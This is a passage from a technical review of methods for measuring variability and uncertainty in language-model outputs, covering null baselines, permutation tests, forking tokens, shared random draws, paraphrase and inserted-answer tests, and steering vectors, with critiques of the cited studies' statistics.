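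Sampling noise alone can make continuations differ often. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o-mini's output back to it for 30 steps, inserted extra text at one step, and sorted the final texts into clusters. When the model kept a running transcript, up to about 67% of the perturbed runs ended in a different cluster from an unperturbed run of the same prompt. But two unperturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Kaplanski subtracts the second rate from the first to get a largest effect of about 32 percentage points.

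Subtracting the disagreement among unperturbed runs from the disagreement between conditions can give a misleading result. Suppose unperturbed runs split 60/40 between two end states, so that two of them differ 48% of the time. If the inserted text sends every run to the first end state, a perturbed run and an unperturbed one differ only 40% of the time. Subtraction then gives an effect of −8 percentage points, although 40% of the probability has moved. This can be fixed by also measuring how often two perturbed runs differ, which here is 0%. Twice the disagreement between the conditions, minus the disagreement within each, is $0.80-0.48-0=0.32$. This is the squared L2 distance between the two distributions, and its estimate averages zero when nothing has changed.

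Subtracting the average noise from a total variation distance can also be a mistake. If an intervention changes a 50/50 split to 80/20, samples of 30 give an average distance of almost exactly the true 0.30, because noise is about as likely to reduce a large difference as to increase it. Subtracting 0.10 for noise would give 0.20, which is too low. It's better to estimate how often noise alone would produce a distance at least as large as the one observed.

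### Permutation tests

A permutation test answers that question without any further sampling. Rauba and colleagues use one with their distance for embedded text, but it works with any divergence measure:

1. Measure the divergence between the baseline replies and the changed replies.
2. Pool all the replies and randomly divide them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Measure the divergence between the new sets.
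4. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled divergence is at least as large as the real one.

If the intervention has no effect, it doesn't matter which set a continuation came from, so the real divergence should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of all divergences, counting the real one, that are at least as large as the real one. Suppose 30 baseline continuations split 15/15 and 30 changed ones split 21/9. The total variation is 0.20 and the p-value is about 0.19, so noise could easily explain the difference. With 200 continuations in each set, splits of 100/100 and 140/60 have the same total variation, but the p-value is below 0.001.

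Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. For GPT-4, acting as a doctor gave a divergence of 0.22, which was not statistically significant, while acting as a comedian gave a significant divergence of 0.32. Acting as a child gave 0.27 for both GPT-4 and GPT-2, but only GPT-2's result was significant. Comparing raw divergences between models therefore requires knowing how much each model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

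They conclude that the larger models responded sensibly, changing their replies for some of the non-medical roles but not for the medical ones, while the smaller models showed no such pattern. But Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, showed this pattern at least as clearly as GPT-4. With eight roles and nine models, about four of the 72 tests should reach the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. Eighteen reached it, so some effects are real, but we can't tell which ones at that threshold. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This makes false alarms rarer but real effects harder to detect, so it usually requires larger samples.

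A difference that clearly exceeds sampling noise may still not come from the property being tested. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases, so the model may have been sensitive to any change in wording.

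Yang and colleagues then compared both kinds of baseline on 100 patient descriptions, using four kinds of edit, three yes-or-no questions and two Llama models. With ten answers per prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations showed more change than sampling noise could explain. Only two of those 14 showed significantly more change than paraphrases meant to change a similar number of tokens. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to two.

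The right baseline depends on the claim. A claim that a model is sensitive to gender needs the paraphrase baseline, because a gender edit also changes the wording. The sampling baseline is enough for finding forking tokens, since a token counts as a fork even if it changes the answer only through its wording.

### What 200 continuations per token reveal

*Forking Fast* applies the null comparison to the token-by-token method. Bigelow and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions from tinyMMLU, a shortened version of MMLU. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reasons at greater length, and they resampled it at every sentence. They drew 200 continuations for each plausible next token, up from 30 in the original experiments, and generated 1.77 billion tokens in total. An AI agent called Silico carried out the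 research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

For two development questions, they drew 1,000 continuations per token, split them into non-overlapping subsets of equal size, and measured the total variation distance between subsets. If this distance falls as one over the square root of the sample size, plotting it against sample size on logarithmic axes gives a slope of −0.5. The measured slope was −0.49, and the distances were within 2% of what independent sampling predicts. On the full set of questions, the slopes were between −0.46 and −0.48. The distance between separate runs was 0.0451, barely more than the 0.0442 between subsets of a single run.

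This result was almost guaranteed, because independent samples from a fixed prefix have to behave this way. It confirms that nothing else in the procedure was adding noise, but it doesn't show whether neighbouring positions have similar outcome distributions. It is more informative that the plotted distributions became smooth almost everywhere as the number of continuations grew, with sharp changes at only a few positions.

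Some of this smoothness arises because the more probable a token is, the less it can change the distribution of outcomes. For example, a measured jump of 0.20 at a token with a probability of 0.95 must be mostly noise. This check needs no extra data, since the method already records the token probabilities.

Text generation is therefore less volatile from one token to the next than it first appeared. Much of the jaggedness in plots based on 30 continuations was noise, and most tokens hardly affect the answer. But the sharp forks remain. In the analysis of forks, 35 questions had a jump of more than 0.15 between neighbouring positions, and 21 had one of more than 0.20. Jumps just above 0.10, the lowest threshold, are less certain. Even with 200 continuations per position, a 200-token response that stayed evenly split between two answers would show about eight jumps above 0.10 by chance. It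 would have about a 1% chance of showing any above 0.20.

Sampling noise doesn't easily explain the low survival rates in the original experiments. With two possible answers, those experiments required a shift of 0.42. Two samples of 30 continuations from the same even split would differ by more than that only about once in 800 comparisons. The noise would be far larger if the original code weighted each continuation by its own probability, as the printed formula does, because a few short continuations could then dominate the estimate.

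### Borrowing samples from neighbouring tokens

If neighbouring positions usually have nearly the same outcome distribution, their continuations can be pooled. Twenty continuations at each of ten such positions are about as informative as 200 at one. The danger is pooling across a fork, which would turn a sudden change into a gradual one. The estimator in *Forking Fast* tries to avoid this in three steps:

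1. **Segmentation.** A change-point algorithm called PELT divides the response into segments. It adds a boundary only if the improvement in fit outweighs a fixed penalty.
2. **Kernel pooling.** Within each segment, the estimate for a position combines the answer counts from all nearby positions, giving closer ones more weight.
3. **Cross-validation.** The method chooses the penalty, the width of the pooling window and the measure of fit by testing them on held-out data. With 20 continuations per position, it fits the model to 16, predicts the other four, and repeats this for each group of four.

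For Llama, Bigelow and colleagues report how many times more unsmoothed continuations it would take to reach the same average accuracy:

| Continuations per position | Resampling every token | Resampling every fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Smoothing thus made estimates from five continuations per token as accurate as unsmoothed estimates from about 110. This is also the best evidence that the distributions are smooth across positions, because pooling positions with different distributions would have made the estimates worse.

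These gains are averages over all positions, most of which are far from a fork, so they are a poor guide to how well the method preserves forks. Without the segmentation step, the method kept 93% to 96% of the average improvement but blurred the forks. In one DeepSeek response, the error rose from 0.009 to 0.272.

Near forks, the full estimator did better than the unsmoothed data at a threshold of 0.10, no better at 0.15, and slightly worse at 0.20. Some of the jumps above 0.10 may be noise, so the estimator may look best at that threshold partly because it correctly smooths them away. Its 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value 90% of the time, contained the observed value only 48% to 64% of the time on the development questions. Bigelow and colleagues recommend using only the point estimates. A researcher who finds an apparent fork should draw fresh continuations on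 both sides of it. Reusing the original ones would exaggerate the fork's size, because the position was selected for its large measured jump.

Resampling only every few tokens also saves tokens. Without smoothing, it gave better average accuracy for the same number of generated tokens, because each resampled position got more continuations. With smoothing, the spacing made little difference to average efficiency, but wider spacing still increased the error near forks. With 30 continuations per position, the error within ten tokens of a fork was 0.067 when resampling every fourth token, 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. Spacing wider than sixteen tokens hardly increased the error further, because the method had by then effectively missed the fork.

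A search in stages could avoid much of this loss by resampling every 16 tokens, finding neighbouring checkpoints that differ, and then testing the position halfway between them. Four rounds of halving would locate a single fork exactly, but the search would miss two forks that cancelled out between checkpoints. Bigelow and colleagues suggest choosing positions adaptively as future work. It is also not yet known whether the curves are equally smooth for larger models, open-ended answers, or reasoning much longer than the study's continuations, which had at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek.

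### Reusing the same random draws

Another way to reduce noise is to give the baseline and the variant the same luck. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max method. At each step $t$, the sampler draws a random number $g_{t,w}$ from a Gumbel distribution for every token $w$, adds it to the token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

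$$x_t=\arg\max_w\,\bigl[\log p(w\mid x_{<t})+g_{t,w}\bigr]$$

The researcher samples each token with exactly its intended probability, then changes a token and generates the rest of the text with the same random numbers at each position. Setting the same random seed isn't enough, because the changed run starts partway through the text and would use the first random numbers at a later position than the original run did.

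Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If an intervention raises A's probability to 0.7, reusing the same random draw must pick A again. With an independent draw, the perturbed run could produce B by chance, which would look like an effect of the intervention.

Using the same random draws for both runs in a pair can greatly reduce the number of pairs needed when answers are short. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.5 to 0.6, and there is only one alternative. Independent pairs of runs disagree 50% of the time, while pairs with shared draws disagree 10% of the time, which equals the total variation distance between the two answer distributions. The variance of the estimated difference falls from 0.49 to 0.09 per pair, so about a fifth as many pairs give the same precision. If the intervention has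 no effect, the two runs in each pair with shared draws are identical. A permutation test on these pairs must swap labels only within each pair, because the two runs are not independent.

Sharing random numbers helps less in longer text, because once the two versions contain different words, the same numbers apply to different probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The stories matched for a while, but Lyra ended up regretting her search for treasure and Maeve got back her lost love. In a larger test with 2,000 prompts and two models, text generated after a token replacement stayed closer to the original with shared random numbers than with fresh ones. The test measured edit distance, so it doesn't show how much sharing helps when comparing final answers.

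We also can't tell from a pair like the two captains whether the name affects how *often* the stories end happily. The share of pairs with different outcomes is at least the total variation distance between the two outcome distributions, however the runs are paired, and it can be much higher. That share also depends on the sampler, because two samplers with the same token probabilities can pair the outcomes differently. Shared draws are best used to estimate the difference between the two distributions, which doesn't depend on the pairing.

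The clearest evidence that sharing random draws reduces the number of samples needed comes from comparing models instead of prefixes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that sharing draws cut the samples needed to compare two small Llama models on computer science questions by 40%, and by up to 75% when the models were very similar. It made essentially no difference when the models were very different. Sharing reduces noise if the same draws tend to make both models right or both wrong, but increases it if they tend to make one right and the other wrong. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which studies shared draws in training AI agents, also gives a counterexample to the claim that sharing always reduces variance.

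In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) extend the method to text whose random draws nobody recorded. They sample random numbers that would have produced the observed text and replay them through an altered model. In one experiment, they edited GPT2-XL so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, then replayed sentences that began with words from unrelated Wikipedia articles. The edit distance from the original sentences was about 10% to 15%. With fresh draws, ordinary variation between samples could easily have hidden this small side effect.

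### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt can produce different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the type and number of processors and on the batch size, which is how many requests the computer handles together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites a diagnosis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that this dependence on batch size is a primary reason why most model services seem nondeterministic to their users.

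Rounding changes the text when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where "know" was more likely than "have" in one run, by 49.75% to 43.91%, but "have" was more likely in another, by 46.65% to 46.64%. The researchers ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, more than 90% of a DeepSeek model's responses to a set of maths problems differed between settings. With the more precise 32-bit format, only 2.2% did.

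Different text often leads to the same answer. With BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings was only about 1 percentage point on those maths problems, but 9 points on the 30 harder problems of the 2024 AIME exam. Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in the overall accuracy. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of medical decisions by AI agents, repeated runs of gpt-oss-20b at temperature zero gave different decisions in 22 of 960 comparisons (2.3%). An intervention that changed 2% of its decisions would therefore look the same as no intervention.

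Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also adds variance when the model samples its answers. With 16 answers to each AIME problem, the standard deviation of average accuracy between settings was up to 1.9 points. But sampling noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. Rounding may have done little more than disrupt the fixed random seed, so that each setting drew a fresh sample. If so, it adds little to the error of an outcome distribution estimated from many continuations. Rounding matters more when a study compares one greedy response before and after an intervention, or when two runs share the same random draws and a single rounding difference can separate runs that should have been identical.

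Using 32-bit numbers throughout roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method stores the model's weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It kept the share of differing responses below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version. A method in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) adds less than 4% to response time in small batches, but doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

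Users of a commercial model usually can't control any of this, so the null comparison has to capture it. Running the baseline twice back to back may understate the noise if the server is in the same state both times. Alternating baseline and changed requests throughout the experiment is safer, because both then run under the same range of conditions. The provider may also replace the model partway through. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which reruns the same 150 tasks five times at temperature zero, records the model version returned with every response and stops the experiment if the version changes.

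## Rewording the question or inserting a rival answer

The interventions so far mostly changed text that the model had written. A researcher can also change the prompt in ways that shouldn't alter an answer the model has learned well. They can reword the question, or insert a candidate answer into the prompt and check whether the model then gives that answer.

Rewordings that preserve a question's meaning should also preserve its right answer. If a model answers two such wordings differently, by more than sampling noise can explain, its answer depends partly on the wording. Repeatedly sampling answers to one wording can miss this. Suppose a model answers A 95% of the time after one wording and B 95% of the time after another. Each set of answers has an entropy of 0.20 nats, but the pooled answers are evenly split and have an entropy of 0.69 nats.

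The inference fails if the new wording changes the meaning, because the right answer may change too. Even if the meaning stays the same, a model that changes its answer may still know the right one but be unreliable because it is sensitive to formatting. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which switching from capital to lower-case letters, or changing the spaces between input fields, led to very different responses.

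Some questions also have several right answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" Elsa and Anna are both correct answers, so if one wording produces mostly Elsa and another mostly Anna, the model hasn't made a mistake.

### Ten wordings and two random walks

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, justify rewording with a simplified case in which the question is a point $x$ in space and the answer is a number. They make small random changes of size $\sigma$ that leave the true answer $f^*$ the same, and show that the variance of the model's answer $\hat f$ is approximately

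$$\sigma^2\,\|\nabla\hat f(x)\|^2\sin^2\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the directions in which $\hat f$ and $f^*$ increase fastest. A large variance therefore means that the model responds to changes it should ignore. A small variance is less informative, because a model whose answers were all too high by the same amount would have zero variance.

For real questions, their method works as follows:

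1. ChatGPT writes nine paraphrases, which makes ten wordings including the original.
2. The model answers each wording five times.
3. The method randomly picks one of the five answers for each wording.
4. It measures how similar the ten questions are to one another, and does the same for the ten answers. Each set of similarities defines a Markov chain, here a random walk that is more likely to move between similar items.
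5. Starting from an answer, it takes one step among the answers and then one among the questions. It treats the probability of arriving at wording $x_i$ from answer $y_j$ as $P(x_i\mid y_j)$, the probability that $x_i$ was the input behind $y_j$.
6. It calculates the score below and averages it over 30 repetitions of steps 3 to 5.

$$\text{Inv-Entropy}=-\sum_{i=0}^{9}P(x_i\mid y_i)\ln P(x_i\mid y_i)$$

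Song and colleagues describe this as an inverse approach that measures how diverse the inputs behind a given output are, but the formula uses only the probability of returning from each answer to the wording that produced it. If all ten answers are the same, the wording can't be inferred from the answer, so each probability is about 0.1 and the score about 2.30. If the answers are completely different and every pair of questions has a similarity of 0.9, each probability rises to 0.11 and the score to 2.43.

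The score therefore rises when the answers disagree. The diversity of the inputs behind an answer falls, because it is greatest when all ten wordings lead to the same answer. An entropy calculated over all ten wordings for each answer would fall slightly as the answers diverged.

The score also depends on how similar the paraphrases are. Ten completely different answers score 2.36 if the paraphrases have a similarity of 0.95, but five different answers, each given twice, score 2.43 if the similarity is 0.8. The model with fewer different answers would therefore seem more uncertain. If the method rated all the paraphrases as perfectly similar, the score would be 2.30 whatever the model answered.

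### How well Inv-Entropy detects errors

Song and colleagues tested the method on trivia (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ), real search queries (Natural Questions), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and school maths (GSM8K). They compared it with seven other methods, including semantic entropy, stated confidence and several measures of how similar repeated answers are. These are the AUROC scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo:

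| Dataset | Inv-Entropy | Inv-Entropy with one answer per wording | Semantic entropy | Best of the seven other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.788 | 0.743 | 0.579 | 0.734 |
| SciQ | 0.740 | 0.720 | 0.679 | 0.726 |
| Natural Questions | 0.703 | 0.659 | 0.661 | 0.675 |
| MMLU | 0.780 | 0.604 | 0.518 | 0.648 |
| GSM8K | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.589 | 0.678 |

Inv-Entropy came first on all five datasets, but its scores have standard deviations of about 0.05, and its lead is clearly larger than that only on MMLU. Those standard deviations are surprisingly large for the 1,000 questions that Song and colleagues sampled from each dataset. Many percentages in another of their tests are multiples of 1/98, so they may have scored only about 100 questions. With one answer per wording, Inv-Entropy beat the best alternative only on TriviaQA, which suggests that much of its advantage came from drawing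 50 answers per question.

The scores also depend on temperature. Semantic entropy's TriviaQA score of 0.579 matches its score at a temperature of 0.3 in a separate comparison, where it rose to 0.732 at 1.4. Inv-Entropy, with a different similarity model, fell from 0.870 to 0.810 over the same range, and a rival method, LUQ, slightly overtook it at 1.4 with 0.817. This makes sense because repeated answers to one wording rarely differ at a low temperature, while rewording can still reveal variation.

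Scores sometimes differ more between similarity models than between methods, although Song and colleagues call the differences between similarity models modest. Switching from DeBERTa, the model used for the table, to a larger version of the sentence-embedding model SBERT raised Inv-Entropy's score on SciQ from 0.740 to 0.806 but lowered its score on MMLU from 0.780 to 0.634. The lower MMLU score would put Inv-Entropy behind the best alternative.

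They also developed GAAP, a genetic algorithm that produces more varied wordings. It replaces important words with synonyms, broader terms, or narrower terms, deletes some, and recombines parts of the resulting sentences. GAAP achieved higher AUROC than ordinary paraphrasing for both models on all three datasets where they compared the two methods.

However, some of GAAP's wordings clearly change the meaning. One question asks which golfer won both the British and US Open championships in 1982. GAAP changed "golfer" to "driver" and "championships" to "triple_crown", so a model could reasonably give a different answer. The results may still help detect errors, because a model that firmly associates the 1982 double with Tom Watson might name him despite the odd wording, while a less certain model might not. But the method would then be measuring resistance to a misleading prompt, and the argument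 about questions with the same meaning would no longer apply.

### Spreading the samples over paraphrases

SPUQ, an earlier method that Xiang Gao and colleagues published in 2024, randomly changed both the wording of the prompt and the sampling temperature, then measured how much the answers varied. According to Song and colleagues, on average it halved expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a method's confidence and its accuracy.

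Cox and colleagues tested temperature changes and prompt changes separately on GPT-3.5. Changing the temperature made uncertainty better at predicting errors but also made the answers less accurate. Paraphrasing improved the prediction of errors without making the answers less accurate, and it helped more than adding irrelevant tokens or changing the system message (the general instructions that precede the conversation).

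They also asked how best to divide a fixed number of answers among wordings. They turned each answer into an embedding and used the total variance of the embeddings as the uncertainty score. On TriviaQA, six answers to one wording gave an AUROC of 0.790, 12 answers to one wording gave 0.835, and one answer to each of six wordings gave 0.849. On Natural Questions, one answer to each of six wordings did about as well as 12 answers to one wording, at 0.696 compared with 0.692. When only a few answers can be sampled, adding a new wording therefore often helps more than sampling another answer to the old one.

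Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but their experiments don't test calibration in the strict sense because AUROC measures only ranking. They explain the improvement by arguing that models overfit to particular wordings, so the spread of answers to one wording misrepresents the uncertainty about the question. They estimate the distribution for the question by averaging equally over paraphrases, which is a simplification because people use some wordings much more often than others.

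The benefit of paraphrasing depended on how the model was trained. Cox and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which Meta trained further using human feedback. With 12 answers, moving from one wording to six raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base model's AUROC barely changed, from 0.875 to 0.881 on TriviaQA and from 0.778 to 0.779 on Natural Questions. On both datasets, repeated answers to one wording already gave the base model a higher AUROC than the chat model reached with six wordings.

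Their direct measure of sensitivity to wording is harder to interpret. It divides the variance between wordings, $U_e$, by the total variance, $U_t$:

$$\rho=\frac{U_e+\epsilon}{U_t+2\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=0.0001$$

On TriviaQA, with two wordings and six answers to each, the ratio was 38.0% for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model. Cox and colleagues give 16.7% as the value for a model that ignores the wording, since sampling noise alone makes the averages for different wordings differ. But if all 12 answers are the same, both variances are zero and the formula gives 50%. If the reported ratios are averages over questions, questions with unanimous answers would raise them. Chat models may give unanimous answers more often, because training on human feedback tends to concentrate their answers.

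This problem disappears with six wordings and two answers to each, because the ratio should be about 50% whether the answers all agree or vary in a way that doesn't depend on the wording. The measured ratios were between 52.8% and 54.6%, so wording had some effect, but the two models differed by only about one percentage point. The AUROC results are therefore better evidence than these ratios that the chat model's uncertainty depends more on wording.

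### Why a knowledgeable model should ignore an inserted answer

Neither rewording the question nor measuring the spread of answers to one wording can easily distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that knows several right answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the answer distribution alone can always separate the two cases. For example, a model evenly split between two answers may be exactly right if the question has two equally common answers, or very uncertain if it has only one.

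A coin example shows how a second measurement can help. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair, and another knows that a different coin always lands on the same side, but not which side. Both give heads a probability of 50%. After seeing their coin land on heads once, the first person still says 50% and the second says 100%. When tosses are independent, seeing one helps someone predict the next only if they don't already know the coin's probabilities.

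*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to training. It trains a model to predict pairs of independent answers to the same question, and lets the model see one answer while predicting the other. If the model can already predict the correct probability of each answer, seeing the first doesn't help it predict the second. The more the model "cheats" by using the first answer, the more information it lacked about how likely each answer was.

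*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning using only prompts. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) describes the method as sampling several answers, adding each to the original prompt, and asking the model again. The method groups the answers by meaning and calculates the mutual information $I(A;B)$ between the inserted answer $A$ and the new answer $B$. If the model is evenly split between two answers and remains so after either is inserted, the mutual information is zero. If it instead repeats the inserted answer 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats.

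Independence also makes it possible to put a lower bound on the model's error without knowing the right answer. Let $r$ be the true distribution of answers. Two independent answers then have the joint distribution $r(a)\,r(b)$, whereas the model's distribution over pairs is $q(a,b)=q(a)\,q(b\mid a)$. Here $q(a)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to the original prompt, and $q(b\mid a)$ is the probability that it gives answer $b$ after someone inserts $a$. The KL divergence between them separates into three parts:

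$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(a,b)\parallel r(a)\,r(b)\bigr)=I(A;B)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_A\parallel r)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_B\parallel r)$$

The distributions $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the marginal distributions of the model's first and second answers. Since KL divergence is never negative, the model's distribution over pairs must differ from the truth by at least $I(A;B)$. Low mutual information does not imply low error, however. A model that always gives the same false answer has zero mutual information, although its error is as large as it could be.

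### Copying without ignorance

The bound applies to pairs of answers, so it doesn't show that the model's *first* answer was wrong. For example, a model might correctly give heads and tails equal probability for a fair coin, but always repeat whichever result someone inserts. The mutual information between its first and second answers would be 0.69 nats, the maximum for two possible answers, even though its only mistake is to treat the inserted result as relevant.

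Tomov and colleagues prove a similar result for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. If each model is certain of a different answer, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is highest, but the average prediction is exactly right when all the answers are equally common.

If a model always copies the inserted answer, the mutual information equals the entropy of its original answers. The test then gives the same result as semantic entropy but takes more computation. Similarly, if the model copies a fixed share of the time and otherwise answers as before, the mutual information depends only on that share and the original answer distribution. The inserted answer adds useful information only if the model copies more often when it doesn't know the answer.

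The model might copy anyway because statements within a document are usually consistent with one another. A model trained to predict text should therefore treat a date from the first paragraph as likely to reappear in the third. The independence argument also requires separate draws from the true distribution, and two sentences in the same prompt don't look like separate draws.

A model may also treat the prompt as evidence. Suppose it gives answer A a probability of 90% and the only alternative, B, 10%. If someone inserts B into the prompt and the model treats inserted answers as 95% reliable, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of A to 32%. If A had started at 99.9%, it would fall only to 98%. The effect of an inserted answer therefore depends on how much weight the model gives the prompt as well as on its initial probabilities.

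Sometimes a knowledgeable model should respond to an inserted answer by giving a different one. If the prompt already names Elsa as a princess in *Frozen*, a helpful reply to the repeated question might be Anna. If the model always switched to the other name, the mutual information would be high because the model knew both answers.

### Do models copy more when they don't know?

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues tested this directly in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024). They first trained a small model on artificial questions with one-bit answers. Some questions had a fixed answer that the model could memorise, while others had a new random answer each time, and the first bit of each question indicated its kind. When the researchers inserted an answer, the model moved towards it on the fixed questions, whether or not it was correct, but ignored it on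 the random ones. The independence argument requires this behaviour, although the artificial questions made the distinction unusually clear.

They then tried a similar method on Wikipedia text. For each of the model's most likely next tokens, they built an input from the prompt, that token, a marker for the start of a new document, and the prompt again. If the entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply for at least one inserted token, they took this as a sign of missing knowledge.

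Ahdritz and colleagues could not directly check whether a next token was knowable, so they used a larger model as a substitute. If LLaMA 7B was uncertain but LLaMA 65B was almost sure, they classed the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic. The inserted tokens predicted this classification with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for the original entropy. So LLaMA 7B copied somewhat more when the missing information was available to a better model.

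But the result depended on the marker between the two copies of the prompt. Without it, the AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.56 in a test with LLaMA 30B as the larger model. This fits the point about documents, because the marker makes the inserted text look like a separate source. Inserting random tokens instead of likely ones still gave an AUROC of 0.61, so part of the signal didn't depend on offering the model a plausible answer.

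The method failed on Pythia, another family of models. Pythia tended to repeat the inserted text word for word whatever the prompt, and the AUROC on Wikipedia was 0.53 to 0.54, no better than the original entropy. A model's tendency to copy can therefore hide any signal about its knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that differences in how developers marked document boundaries during training contributed to the copying, but they didn't establish the cause.

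Newer work also suggests that models often defer to the prompt. *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* reports that correct information in the prompt made answers more accurate and more confident, while misleading information often led to confident mistakes.

*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) examines multiple-choice answers after a rebuttal. On a question with five options, models that had initially done badly mostly rose to about 20% correct, which is chance, while better models stayed about the same or got worse. The prompts used 20 fictitious pairs of a response and a rebuttal, the number needed to combine each option with every other. If the pairs did cover every combination, a model that always adopted the rebuttal's answer would be right in exactly 20% of cases. The rise to 20% could therefore come from deference to the rebuttal alone.

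### A test on computer code

Sharma and David compared the mutual-information method with semantic entropy on programming problems. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct for five programs per problem, inserted each into the prompt, and asked again. They used symbolic execution, which checks how programs behave for whole classes of input at once, to decide whether two programs were equivalent. On easy problems, the share of tests that the leading program passed had a correlation of −0.56 with their version of semantic entropy and −0.22 with mutual information. With the weaker model codegen-6B-mono, the correlations were −0.24 and −0.17.

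They suggest that mutual information did worse because the problems were unambiguous, which left little aleatoric uncertainty for it to remove. Tomov and colleagues' theory supports this explanation. When a question has only one right answer, a model that spreads its probability widely can't give that answer a high probability, so entropy is already a useful sign of missing knowledge.

The measure that did best in the comparison, however, has an error in its definition. Sharma and David's entropy formula adds up $-\log p$ over the groups of programs without weighting each group by its probability, so very unlikely groups count the most. In their worked example, three groups with probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001 score about 7.4, although their actual entropy is only 0.005 nats. The example also gives a mutual information of 2.18 nats, but with three groups it can't exceed $\ln 3\approx1.10$.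 This second error may be confined to the example.

A fairer test would use questions with several right answers as well as questions with only one, and would separately measure how readily the model defers to an inserted answer. One control is to insert false answers into questions that the model otherwise always answers correctly. The mutual-information method lacks this control because it inserts only answers that the model itself generated. If the model abandons answers it otherwise gives reliably, then changing its answer to a harder question is weak evidence that it lacked knowledge.

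## Perturbing the model's internal state

A researcher who can run a model directly can keep the text fixed and alter the model's hidden states or the weights that produce them. A directed perturbation pushes the hidden states towards a chosen answer to test how easily the model changes its answer. A random perturbation tests whether the answer stays the same.

Random perturbations usually have to be much larger than a steering vector to have the same effect. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and a random vector in 3,000 dimensions typically has only about $1/\sqrt{3000}$, or one fifty-fifth, of its length in any given direction. To move a hidden state as far towards one answer as a steering vector does, random noise must be about 55 times as long, and nearly all of it pushes the state in directions unrelated to that answer.

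### Steering towards an answer

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, asked whether a model's hidden states reflect the answers it could still reach. They used Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model. To build a steering vector for answer A, they sampled 500 responses that ended in A and 500 that ended in something else, then subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first:

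$$s^{(A)}=\frac{1}{500}\sum h^{(A)}-\frac{1}{500}\sum h^{(\text{not }A)}$$

They computed such vectors at different tokens and kept the one that best separated the two groups on new responses, with about 80% accuracy. In their main example, this vector came from layer 12 at token 200, near the end of the response.

At each token $t$ along a base path, they then added the vector to the hidden state, kept adding it at every token the model generated afterwards, and sampled ten continuations. Steering success is the share of these continuations that end in A, minus $o_t(A)$, the share that would end in A without steering.

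In the main example, selling a book for 27.50 gives a 10% profit, and the model is asked for the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and ended with a 3% loss. Steering towards the right answer worked fairly often before the word "loss". At that word, the probability of the right answer dropped sharply, and the success rate of steering fell to nearly zero.

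Across the tokens in this response, steering success and the unsteered probability of the right answer had a correlation of 0.57, both on logarithmic scales. The correlation averaged 0.64 over four examples. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model's final answer is uncertain, and that steering success is a promising estimate of uncertainty.

### Does steering success measure uncertainty?

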